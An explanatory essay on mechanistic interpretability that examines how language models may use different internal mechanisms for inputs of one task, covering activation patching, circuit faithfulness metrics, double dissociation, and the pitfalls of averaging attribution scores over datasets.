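# How neural networks produce one behaviour by different mechanisms on different inputs

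## How researchers look for the mechanism behind a model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text, and many such models correctly complete both "2 + 2 =" and "347 + 485 =". We can't tell from the answers alone whether the network reached them in the same way. The first sum is so common in written text that training may have stored its answer, which the network then produces by lookup. Few texts contain the second, so a correct 832 more plausibly comes from computation, meaning steps that would also work on sums absent from the training data. This is only a guess, and accuracy scores can't confirm it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured 97.2% accuracy on two-number addition for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A model could get that score by using one method for all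 sums or a dozen methods for different ones.

A behaviour (or task) is an input-output pattern that a researcher chooses, such as "completes additions correctly". A mechanism is the set of network parts, and the interactions between them, that cause the output on a given input. A task shows within-task diversity when the network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. The tools for detecting this diversity come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers built most of these tools for the somewhat different purpose of finding which parts of a network carry out a given task.

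### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or numbers. Models differ in how they do this. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Llama models represent most two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, but GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 do not. This matters for work on arithmetic because a network that receives "485" as a single token doesn't receive its digits separately.

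The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector over a series of layers. The vector at a token's position, as it is updated, is called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written to it so far. Most of these outputs come from attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. An MLP layer consists of many neurons, each of which outputs a single number that depends on what the stream contains. The value that any of these parts takes on a particular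 input is its activation.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Each run produces one token, so a longer answer takes repeated runs, each with the previous output appended to the input. Partly for that reason, most studies of mechanism use tasks with one-token answers.

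The usual test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Success is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and objects without changing the template. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still cites these reasons for choosing the task, along with the large literature available for comparison. The standard measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong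 one 99.3% of the time.

### Changing one part and watching the output

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing a component can break the model even if that component had little to do with the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and switched to mean ablation, replacing an attention head's output with its average over sentences of the same template containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying but preserves the fact that it was a name.

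Activation patching is more targeted, because it replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with landmarks. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activation with the saved value, and measure the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Repeating this for every component shows where the information travels in the model.

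The contents of such a map depend on the second prompt. If the researcher had patched from an Italian translation of the Colosseum sentence, the same experiment would have located the parts that track the language of the text. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would have located the parts that select which attribute to recall. The experiment doesn't reveal components that behave the same way on both prompts, however much they contribute to the answer.

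Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small using path patching, a refined version of patching that alters a component's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other effects alone. They arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. (A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a behaviour.) Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass that signal to a group called Name Mover Heads, which keeps those heads from attending to the repeated name. The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Together, these steps amount to an algorithm that a person could follow: list the names, remove the repeated one, and output the one that is left.

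Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, because other heads took over their function.

The direction of a patch matters because of this kind of redundancy. Putting a counterfactual activation into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into a counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting one leaves the other working, so the necessity test misses both, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the output needs both heads, corrupting either breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

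Patching every connection separately takes at least one run per connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama has on the order of a million. Researchers therefore mostly work with attribution scores, which estimate how much one component or connection affects the output on one input. For a connection from u to v, the common method, edge attribution patching, computes

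score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's activation on the normal prompt, z′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and ∇L the slope of the loss (the task measure with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input. Two forward runs and one backward run then score all the connections at once.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the normal prompt holds all the way to the counterfactual one, but it often doesn't. A connection can have a slope near zero at the normal prompt, and so score near zero, yet still matter a great deal. Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts (five, in practice). *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked circuit-finding methods, and a variant of this method, EAP-IG, did best on average. On the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B it even beat exact patching by a wide margin, though exact patching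 ran on fewer examples there because it takes more compute, which may explain part of the gap. Both exact patching and the estimates assess each connection alone, and removing many together can have quite a different effect.

### Probes, steering, features and attribution graphs

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that place in the network. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene on the network.

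One such intervention is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. The direction is often the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Adding a large enough vector can produce activations that no real input would. Patching in activations from a counterfactual prompt largely avoids this problem, which is a major reason researchers use it.

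Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions are called features, and many of them seem to correspond to something a person can name, but they are not necessarily the units the model itself uses to compute. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, features were no better than the activation vector's individual dimensions at isolating quantities the task should require, such as the carried one in an addition.

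Attribution graphs map which features influenced one answer. Ameisen and colleagues presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the model's MLP layers with more interpretable components and trace the steps of the computation through this replacement model. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output, with separate error nodes for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Each graph is computed for a single prompt rather than averaged over a dataset, so what it shows may not hold for other prompts.

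### From a dataset to a circuit

Most circuits in the literature come from a procedure that works on whole datasets. For addition, with the choices that Rai and colleagues made, it runs like this:

1. Define the task by a dataset. Theirs had 600 prompts of the form "10 + 50 =" for finding the circuit and 200 more for testing it.
2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual of the same form and length but a different answer, such as "27 + 13 =". For the indirect-object task, the counterfactual replaces the second "John" with a random third name, so that no name repeats.
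3. Compute an attribution score for every connection on every prompt.
4. Average each connection's scores over the dataset.
5. Keep the top-ranked connections. Some researchers fix the size in advance, say 5% of all connections, and others take the smallest set that reaches a target level of performance, usually 80% or more.
6. Measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left working. The model runs on the test prompts, and every connection outside the circuit carries its activation from the counterfactual prompt.

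Research groups differ most in how they select connections for the circuit. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by adding connections greedily than by cutting the ranked list at a fixed point. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, resampled the data to find connections with consistent scores, and replaced greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole set.

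The usual formula for faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, C is the circuit, "full" is the intact model, and "empty" is the model with every connection corrupted. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on the indirect-object task and the empty circuit 0.5. A circuit that reaches 3.3 has a faithfulness of (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of what separates the working model from the corrupted one.

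The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit at 4.7 in the same example would score 1.2, and one at −0.2 would score −0.2. Scores above 1 occur because networks contain parts that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that suppress the name the Name Movers promote, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Whether to leave such parts out depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues distinguish between searching for components that help performance and searching for all components that affect it in either direction, and they score the two differently.

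Older papers don't always use this formula. Wang and colleagues compared logit differences directly, without subtracting a baseline. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance.

A faithfulness score also applies only to the kind of input in the dataset. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The heads that normally detect the repeated "John" also attended to the second "Mary". None of the sentences used to find the circuit repeated both names, so the analysis did not cover what the heads do in this case.

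The workflow also assumes that a single mechanism handles every example in the dataset. This is the hypothesis in what Rai and colleagues call a hypothesis-driven workflow, but no step tests it. Researchers commonly write of "the IOI circuit", in the singular. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces this habit to the expectation that each model and task has one stable circuit to find. The procedure's results cannot contradict that expectation, because it is designed to return one circuit per task. If "2 + 2 =" and "347 + 485 =" run through different parts of a network, the averaging in step 4 can merge both sets of parts into one circuit, and the output doesn't show which parts were used for which sum.

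## What would show that two inputs are handled by different mechanisms

Researchers might find that "2 + 2 =" and "347 + 485 =" depend on different parts of a network. At least four quite different arrangements can produce such a finding, so it doesn't by itself establish that the network adds in two different ways.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Imagine a small network that adds two numbers and contains two groups of components, A and B.

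In switching, the input determines which group produces the output. Suppose group A stores the answers to sums of single-digit numbers, group B adds column by column and carries, and a gate lets only one of them affect the output. The answer to "2 + 2" then comes from A, and the answer to "347 + 485" comes from B.

Parallel mechanisms contribute to the output on the same input. Without the gate, both groups might raise the logit of the right answer on every sum, with A supplying 4 points and B 1 point on "2 + 2", and A supplying 1 and B 4 on "347 + 485". If A supplied all 5 points on the first sum and B all 5 on the second, the network would be switching between mechanisms, so parallel mechanisms and switching differ only in degree.

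A backup part acts only when others are damaged. Suppose A does all the adding, and B outputs nothing while A's signal is present in the residual stream. If a researcher ablates A, B starts adding and the answers stay correct. B can add, but it plays no part in the intact network's answer to either sum. The heads that took over from the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small behaved similarly.

Different components can also carry out the same algorithm. For example, component A might handle sums written in digits and component B sums written in words, but both might add the columns from the right and carry when needed.

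Ablation separates some of these arrangements but not all of them:

| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (A for small sums, B for large) | Small sums fail | Large sums fail | All sums fail |
| Parallel mechanisms | Every sum loses A's share of the logit | Every sum loses B's share | All sums fail |
| Backup (B replaces A) | Little change | No change | All sums fail |
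| One algorithm, different components (A for digits, B for words) | Sums in digits fail | Sums in words fail | All sums fail |

Switching between two methods gives the same pattern as carrying out one method twice, so a researcher who sees that pattern needs another test to find out whether A and B add in the same way.

Since the 1960s, philosophers have debated multiple realization, the similar idea that one function can have several physical bases. Hilary Putnam's example in 1967 was pain. Humans and octopuses both seem to feel it, but their nervous systems are so different that pain can hardly be identical to one physical state. Most examples compare species. The closest philosophical parallel to within-task diversity is Terence Horgan's 1993 suggestion, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, that a mental state might have radically different bases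 even within one person at a single moment.

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, made a distinction roughly like the one between switching and parallel mechanisms. In multiple realization, different instances of a function have different bases, while in what he called dissociable realization, every instance has two or more bases. He also warned against counting functions by counting separable parts. Each of a person's kidneys can fail without the other, but both work in the same way and do the same thing, so it seems more reasonable to say that two mechanisms of one kind filter the blood together than that there are two kinds of filtering.

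Biologists use the term degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally (2001) defined in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for instance, several codons (three-letter units of DNA or RNA) can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. It differs from redundancy, which repeats the same structure. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two engines has redundancy, while one with sails and oars has degeneracy. A backup part in a neural network could be either redundant or degenerate.

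A well-known example from neuroscience is Eve Marder's work on the pyloric rhythm, a firing pattern in the crustacean nervous system. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated networks that produce the same rhythm with completely different ion channels and synapses. Recordings from animals confirmed that real pyloric systems also vary in structure while keeping the rhythm. If trained networks are at all like this, matching outputs are poor evidence that the mechanisms match, and finding different components is also poor evidence that the algorithms differ.

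### The counting problem

There is a more radical worry, which is that the number of mechanisms might not be a fact about the network at all. The argument goes like this:

1. A network that follows procedure A on some inputs and procedure B on the rest also follows one procedure: "if the input is of type 1, do A; otherwise do B".
2. A lookup table is a function from inputs to outputs, and so is an addition algorithm. For any finite set of sums, some table gives exactly the same answers as the algorithm.
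3. So descriptions with one mechanism and with two, or with a table and with an algorithm, can agree on every output in the set.
4. Descriptions that agree on every output do not differ about any fact.
5. Therefore there is no fact about how many mechanisms the network uses, or about whether it looks answers up.

The first three steps are right, but step 4 is false because an intact network's outputs on one set of inputs are not the only facts about it. Researchers can learn more by intervening on the network. Damaging one entry of a table makes one sum wrong, whereas damaging a carrying step affects every sum that needs a carry. Researchers can also test new inputs, since a table has no entry for a sum outside the set. The "one program with a branch" description must also include two branches that can break separately, which makes it another way of describing switching.

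Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that we can always join the different physical bases of a function with "or", but the resulting disjunction is very unlikely to be a natural kind or to appear in a scientific law. The same goes for "A or B" as an account of how a network adds. The account is true, but finding that A fails on some unusual format gives no reason to expect that B will. Lawrence Shapiro thought that any laws shared by really different mechanisms must be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Here the shared law would be that A and B both give correct sums, which we already knew from the network's outputs.

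I don't think this reply needs a uniquely correct count, and it doesn't supply one.

 

Shapiro pointed out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. Two groups of attention heads that both do column addition are like those corkscrews for someone asking which algorithm the network uses, but not for someone who wants to disable addition by removing components. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argued that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* adds that the choice is still constrained, because once researchers settle which type they care about, there seems to be a further fact about whether two items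 belong to it.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale noticed in 1999 that claims of multiple realization often depend on describing psychological states coarsely and brain states finely. Interpretability research can easily repeat this mistake. If the behaviour is described only as "adds correctly" and each circuit as a list of a thousand connections, the circuits for two sets of sums will almost always differ somewhere. Anyone claiming that the mechanisms differ should therefore specify whether the difference is in the components, the steps, or both.

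### Double dissociation and its critics

In a double dissociation, damage to A impairs performance only on inputs of type 1, and damage to B impairs it only on inputs of type 2. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the term to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who studied brain injury and in 1955 wanted to know whether the temporal lobes have a specific role in vision. Teuber wanted to find both patients with temporal damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch, and patients with damage elsewhere who showed the reverse. The first group alone wasn't enough, because sight might simply be more vulnerable than touch.

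Karl Lashley's experiments with rats show why damage that impairs one behaviour but spares another isn't enough to establish separate mechanisms. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. This difference can be explained without a separate mechanism for simple mazes. Tim Shallice made the general point in 1988 that if two abilities share a system and one demands more of its resources, damage can remove the demanding one and leave the other intact.

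Suppose ablating one part of a network that does arithmetic leaves it 95% accurate on common sums and 40% accurate on rare ones. A single mechanism could explain this if rare sums need more of it to be working. Now suppose ablating a different part leaves the network 40% accurate on common sums and 90% accurate on rare ones. If both accuracies depended on the condition of one mechanism, and improving its condition never lowered accuracy, then the first ablation must have done more damage, because it left accuracy on rare sums lower. Accuracy on common sums should then be no higher after the first ablation than after the second, but it is 95% after the first and 40% after the second. So either there is more than one mechanism, or improving the mechanism's condition sometimes lowers accuracy.

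John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter pattern in 1988, called reversed association. Performance on the two types must move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. This rules out a single underlying process, provided that such a process would always help or always harm performance on a given type. Researchers don't need to know which. Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that the pattern requires the processes to be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij refuted this in *Beyond Existence* with a counterexample. Suppose performance on one task is p₁ + p₂, and the first process completely determines the second, with p₂ = −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task keeps rising with p₁, the association reverses even though the two processes aren't independent.

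The assumption that improving a component's condition never hurts the output is doubtful for language models, because some components, such as certain attention heads in GPT-2 small, lower the logit of the correct name.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a neural network with a single route and a single mechanism, and explained them as the expected tails of a bell curve of network performance. A researcher who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the two with the most lopsided effects would have this problem. To guard against it, the researcher can choose the ablations using half of the inputs, test them on the other half, and compare the results with random ablations of the same size.

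Even a reliable double dissociation may reflect where the damage falls rather than how the network solves the task. Suppose a network represents 7 and 8 with different neurons but sends both to one shared adder. Ablating the neurons for 7 spoils "7 + 2" and spares "8 + 2", and ablating those for 8 does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though the network adds both pairs of numbers the same way. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly concludes, from systematic damage to a simple electrical system, that double dissociations typically don't reveal a system's modules even when it has them.

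Davies defends double dissociation against the charge that it rests on an invalid rule of logic. He argues that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms by inference to the best explanation, so the strength of the evidence depends on how plausible the other explanations are. Some of these are easier to rule out in neural networks than in brains. Neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients had the same cognitive architecture before their injuries, whereas an interpretability researcher can damage two exact copies of one network.

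### Transfer, interchange and unseen inputs

A transfer test measures whether a circuit found on one set of inputs still works on another. If a circuit found on common sums has a faithfulness of 0.85 on new common sums and 0.30 on rare ones, the rare sums depend on something the circuit lacks. The missing part may only represent larger numbers, with the same adder used for both kinds of sum. The cutoff for including connections can also exaggerate the difference. If each circuit keeps the top 5% of connections, a connection just inside that limit for common sums and just outside it for rare ones appears in only one circuit. A circuit may also work on both sets when their mechanisms differ, because a large enough circuit may include both mechanisms.

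Interchanging internal states, a form of activation patching that tests a precise prediction, gives more direct evidence about the algorithm. Suppose researchers think a network computes the units digit separately from the tens digit. They run it on "23 + 45", save the state that supposedly holds the units digit, 8, and put it into a run on "51 + 26", which normally gives 77. If the network uses the proposed steps on both sums, and the researchers patched the right state, it should output 78. An unchanged 77 would suggest that the second answer doesn't depend on that state, and 68 would suggest that the patch carried over the whole first answer.

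The location of the patch matters because, near the output, a looked-up 77 and a computed 77 may take the same form, and swapping them would then work even if the network arrived at them differently. A failed swap is also ambiguous. The network may compute the same quantity on both inputs but represent it in different directions, or the patch may create a combination of activations that no real input produces.

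Testing a network on inputs absent from its training data can also help distinguish lookup from computation. A network that has only stored answers should fail on a new sum, while one that has learned to add should succeed. But it is hard to be sure that a sum is new to a language model trained on a huge body of text. Failure may only mean that the sum is harder or splits into unfamiliar tokens. Success shows that the network can compute, but not that it does so on familiar inputs, since it may still retrieve the answer to "2 + 2".

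### Lookup and computation as ends of a range

Some mechanisms fit neither label well. For example, a network could learn the sums from "50 + 0" to "50 + 49" by storing fifty answers or by learning a general method of addition. It could also learn a rule that works only for these sums: add 5 to the tens digit of the second number and copy its units digit, so "50 + 37" gives 87.

If the network learned this rule from thirty of the fifty sums, it would get the other twenty right, so it would be computing answers and not only storing them. Yet the rule gives the wrong answer to "51 + 37", and a network would need many more rules like it to cover all sums of two-digit numbers. Such a network resembles a lookup table in which each entry covers many inputs. Rules can cover five inputs, fifty or five thousand, which places them between storing one answer per input and using one method for every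 input.

Lookup can also be a step in a computation. A person adding on paper looks up in memory that 7 + 5 is 12, then computes the full answer by applying a rule for carrying. That rule and a table of the 100 sums of two digits are enough to add numbers of any length.

When a mechanism falls in the middle of the range, measuring which inputs it handles is more informative than choosing a label for it. In the example, researchers could hold out some of the fifty sums during training, then test the network on those and on sums just outside the group, such as "49 + 37" and "51 + 37". Ablation would add a second measurement, because damaging a stored answer should spoil one sum, while damaging the rule should spoil all fifty.

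## How averaging over inputs hides differences between them

Psychologists studying children's arithmetic encountered the problem with averages decades before interpretability researchers did. In the 1970s and 1980s, most accepted that first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time children take should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and average times did in both Europe and North America.

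Robert Siegler tested this account in a 1987 study called "The perils of averaging data over strategies". He timed children from kindergarten to second grade on simple sums and asked them how they had solved each one. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the same straight line as other researchers. But the children described five strategies, most used at least three, and they reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials (Siegler 1988, *Transitions in Strategy Choices*). The other common strategies were counting from one and retrieving the answer from memory.

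Solution times in the 1987 study supported the children's reports of which strategy they had used. On trials where children reported counting up, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in solution times, but for every other strategy it explained less than 40%. Such reports can still be wrong. In a later experiment, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. The choice of strategy also depended on the sum, which is switching, or at least a strong tendency towards it. Children counted up most often on sums like 9 + 1, with one tiny number and one much larger, and retrieved answers most often when both numbers were small.

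An account of about a third of the trials can fit the average of all of them. Suppose a child counts up on half the trials, taking 2 + n seconds, where n is the smaller number, and retrieves the answer from memory on the other half, taking 1 second. The average is 1.5 + n/2 seconds, which is a straight line in n even though n made no difference on half the trials. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that each count takes half a second, when it takes a full second.

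### A circuit for a hundred inputs

The standard procedure for finding circuits averages attribution scores in much the same way. Imagine a task with 100 inputs. The network needs connections a and s on 80 of them, and b and s on the other 20. The scores are as follows:

| Connection | Score on the 80 inputs | Score on the 20 inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
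| b | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Keeping the top two connections gives a circuit of a and s, which works on 80 inputs and fails on 20. If each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the circuit's average faithfulness is 0.8. This meets the usual target, so the search stops and the published circuit omits b.

A circuit with all three connections works on every input, but the network never uses all three on any one input. A reader would naturally assume from the diagram that a, b and s work together. Rai and colleagues got merged circuits like this when they deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset.

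The result also depends on the proportion of each kind of input in the dataset. If 20 inputs had needed a and 80 had needed b, the same procedure would have returned b and s for the same network.

The usual formula for faithfulness can hide even more. It averages the logit differences before dividing, so each input counts in proportion to the gap between the full model and the corrupted one on that input. If the gap is 4 on each of the 80 inputs and 1 on each of the 20, the circuit of a and s scores 320/340, or 0.94, while failing on a fifth of the dataset. Scores above 1 on some inputs can hide the failures completely. Suppose the gaps are equal and the circuit scores 1.25 on each of the 80 inputs, because it leaves out a part of the model that works against the right answer, and 0 on each of the other 20. Its average score is then exactly 1.

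### Effects that cancel and activations that never occur

A connection can matter on every input and still have an average score of zero. Suppose it raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half. Its average is 0, so it ranks below a connection that adds 0.1 everywhere. Averaging the absolute values of the scores fixes this by giving the connection an average of 2, but it also stops errors in the estimates from cancelling. A connection with no real effect, but with estimated scores of +0.5 on half the inputs and −0.5 on the other half, would then average 0.5 instead of 0.

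Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. An attention head might write +3 in some direction when a sum is in digits and −3 when it is in words. Over an even mix of the two, the mean is 0, which the head never produces. Later components have only received +3 or −3 from this head, so they may respond to 0 in a way that they wouldn't on any real input. If accuracy then falls, the researcher can't tell whether the task needs the head's information or whether the unfamiliar value disrupted the network.

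In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) generally prefer mean ablation to zeros or random noise because it keeps activations closer to their usual range. In this example the mean is zero, so mean ablation has no such advantage. They also favour activation patching, which always supplies a value the head can produce, but here that value would be the same as the original half the time.

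Neither mean ablation nor patching removes information that stays constant across the dataset. If every sum in the dataset were written in digits, the head would write +3 every time, and mean ablation would leave it at +3. A circuit that excludes the head could then pass the test while still relying on the head's signal. For this reason, Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so the studies' faithfulness scores aren't directly comparable.

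### Testing the worst inputs

Researchers can look for the inputs on which a circuit does worst, instead of measuring how well it does on average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. Two were the indirect-object and "greater-than" circuits from GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase like "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit was from a four-layer model that predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

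They measured how far each circuit's output was from the full model's using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For each task they sampled a million pairs of a normal prompt and a corrupted (counterfactual) one. With prompts paired as in the original studies, the divergences were:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
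| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The worst case for the indirect-object circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts it failed on look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model's top answer was "Stephen", which is right, and the circuit's was "Jacob", by a wide margin. The greater-than circuit had no such failures, and even on its ten worst pairs its most likely answers were all valid years.

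When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired normal and corrupted prompts freely, so that the place and the object could differ too, the mean for the indirect-object circuit rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They noticed that many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit might activate only in romantic contexts. That would be within-task diversity. But four of the ten worst prompts in that test involved a basketball, and the dataset had only eight objects, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

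Some of the failures are also caused more by the corrupted prompt than by the normal one. In the same test of the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to output a parameter name from that prompt. A large divergence therefore shows that something outside the circuit affects the output for that pair of prompts, but not whether the network uses a different mechanism for the normal prompt.

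By their calculation, this kind of test needs only 1,049 independent samples to give an upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 95% probability, if the researcher uses the sample's 99.5th percentile as the bound. The bound doesn't cover the worst 1% of inputs, though, and a rare mechanism could handle all of those.

### Circuits for single inputs

A more direct way to avoid averaging is to find a separate circuit for each input. Wu and Barez (2025) tried this in *Query Circuits*, with poor results at first. With a budget of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, circuits built from a single indirect-object prompt recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. So scores from the prompt being explained were a poorer guide than scores averaged over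 many prompts.

Wu and Barez blame noise in the slopes used to calculate the attribution scores, and the fact that the scores assess each connection separately. A connection that carries irrelevant information can score high on one prompt by chance, and averaging over prompts reduces the effect of these errors.

To solve this, they generated nine paraphrases of a prompt, built one circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that worked best on the original. For indirect-object prompts, they used other prompts from the dataset instead of paraphrases. They scored each circuit with a measure that penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Under that measure, the circuit with 1.25 on 80 inputs and 0 on the other 20 would average 0.6 instead of 1.

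On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits found using paraphrases of each question averaged about 0.6 on this measure with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about 52% of the connections to reach that level. Averaging each connection's score over a question and its paraphrases did no better than using the question alone, possibly because it lowered the scores of connections needed only for the original wording.

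The 0.6 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten circuits by the same measure they reported. A circuit could score highest by luck without showing how the model normally answers. However, when they compared the circuits for one indirect-object prompt, each with 500 connections, 66 connections appeared in all of them and in the averaged circuit. This overlap makes pure luck less likely, at least for that prompt.

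Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the circuits for single inputs overlap. They studied five models on six tasks, with 1,000 inputs per task, and took the top 10% of components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) as each input's circuit. Components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each input's circuit. When they repeated this with individual MLP neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

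The 88.6% overlap doesn't establish that each task has one mechanism, because a fifth of the inputs could use a different mechanism and the overlap would still be high. The hundred-input example would score about the same. Each input there has a circuit of two connections, and a and s both appear in at least half of the circuits. They make up the whole circuit on 80 inputs and half of it on the other 20, so the average overlap is 90%.

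High overlap in components is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the same components appear in unrelated tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons that could be doing different things on different inputs.

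Different numbers can use different neurons and still go to one shared adder, so the low overlap between neurons doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. Ablating the few neurons that did recur also did far more damage on most tasks than ablating a random set of the same size.

### The case for averaging

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each connection has an average effect over all the inputs that belong to the task, and researchers estimate it from a dataset, which is a sample of those inputs. This average is reasonable to want, but estimating it well takes many inputs. If a connection has an average effect of 0.2 and its scores have a standard deviation of 1, a single score gives almost no information about the average. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation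 divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so with 400 inputs it falls to 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from zero.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for every connection in GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts, and the effects differed widely from prompt to prompt. Fast approximations such as edge attribution patching added further variation. The final circuits changed considerably when the researchers resampled the data, reworded the prompts or altered the settings.

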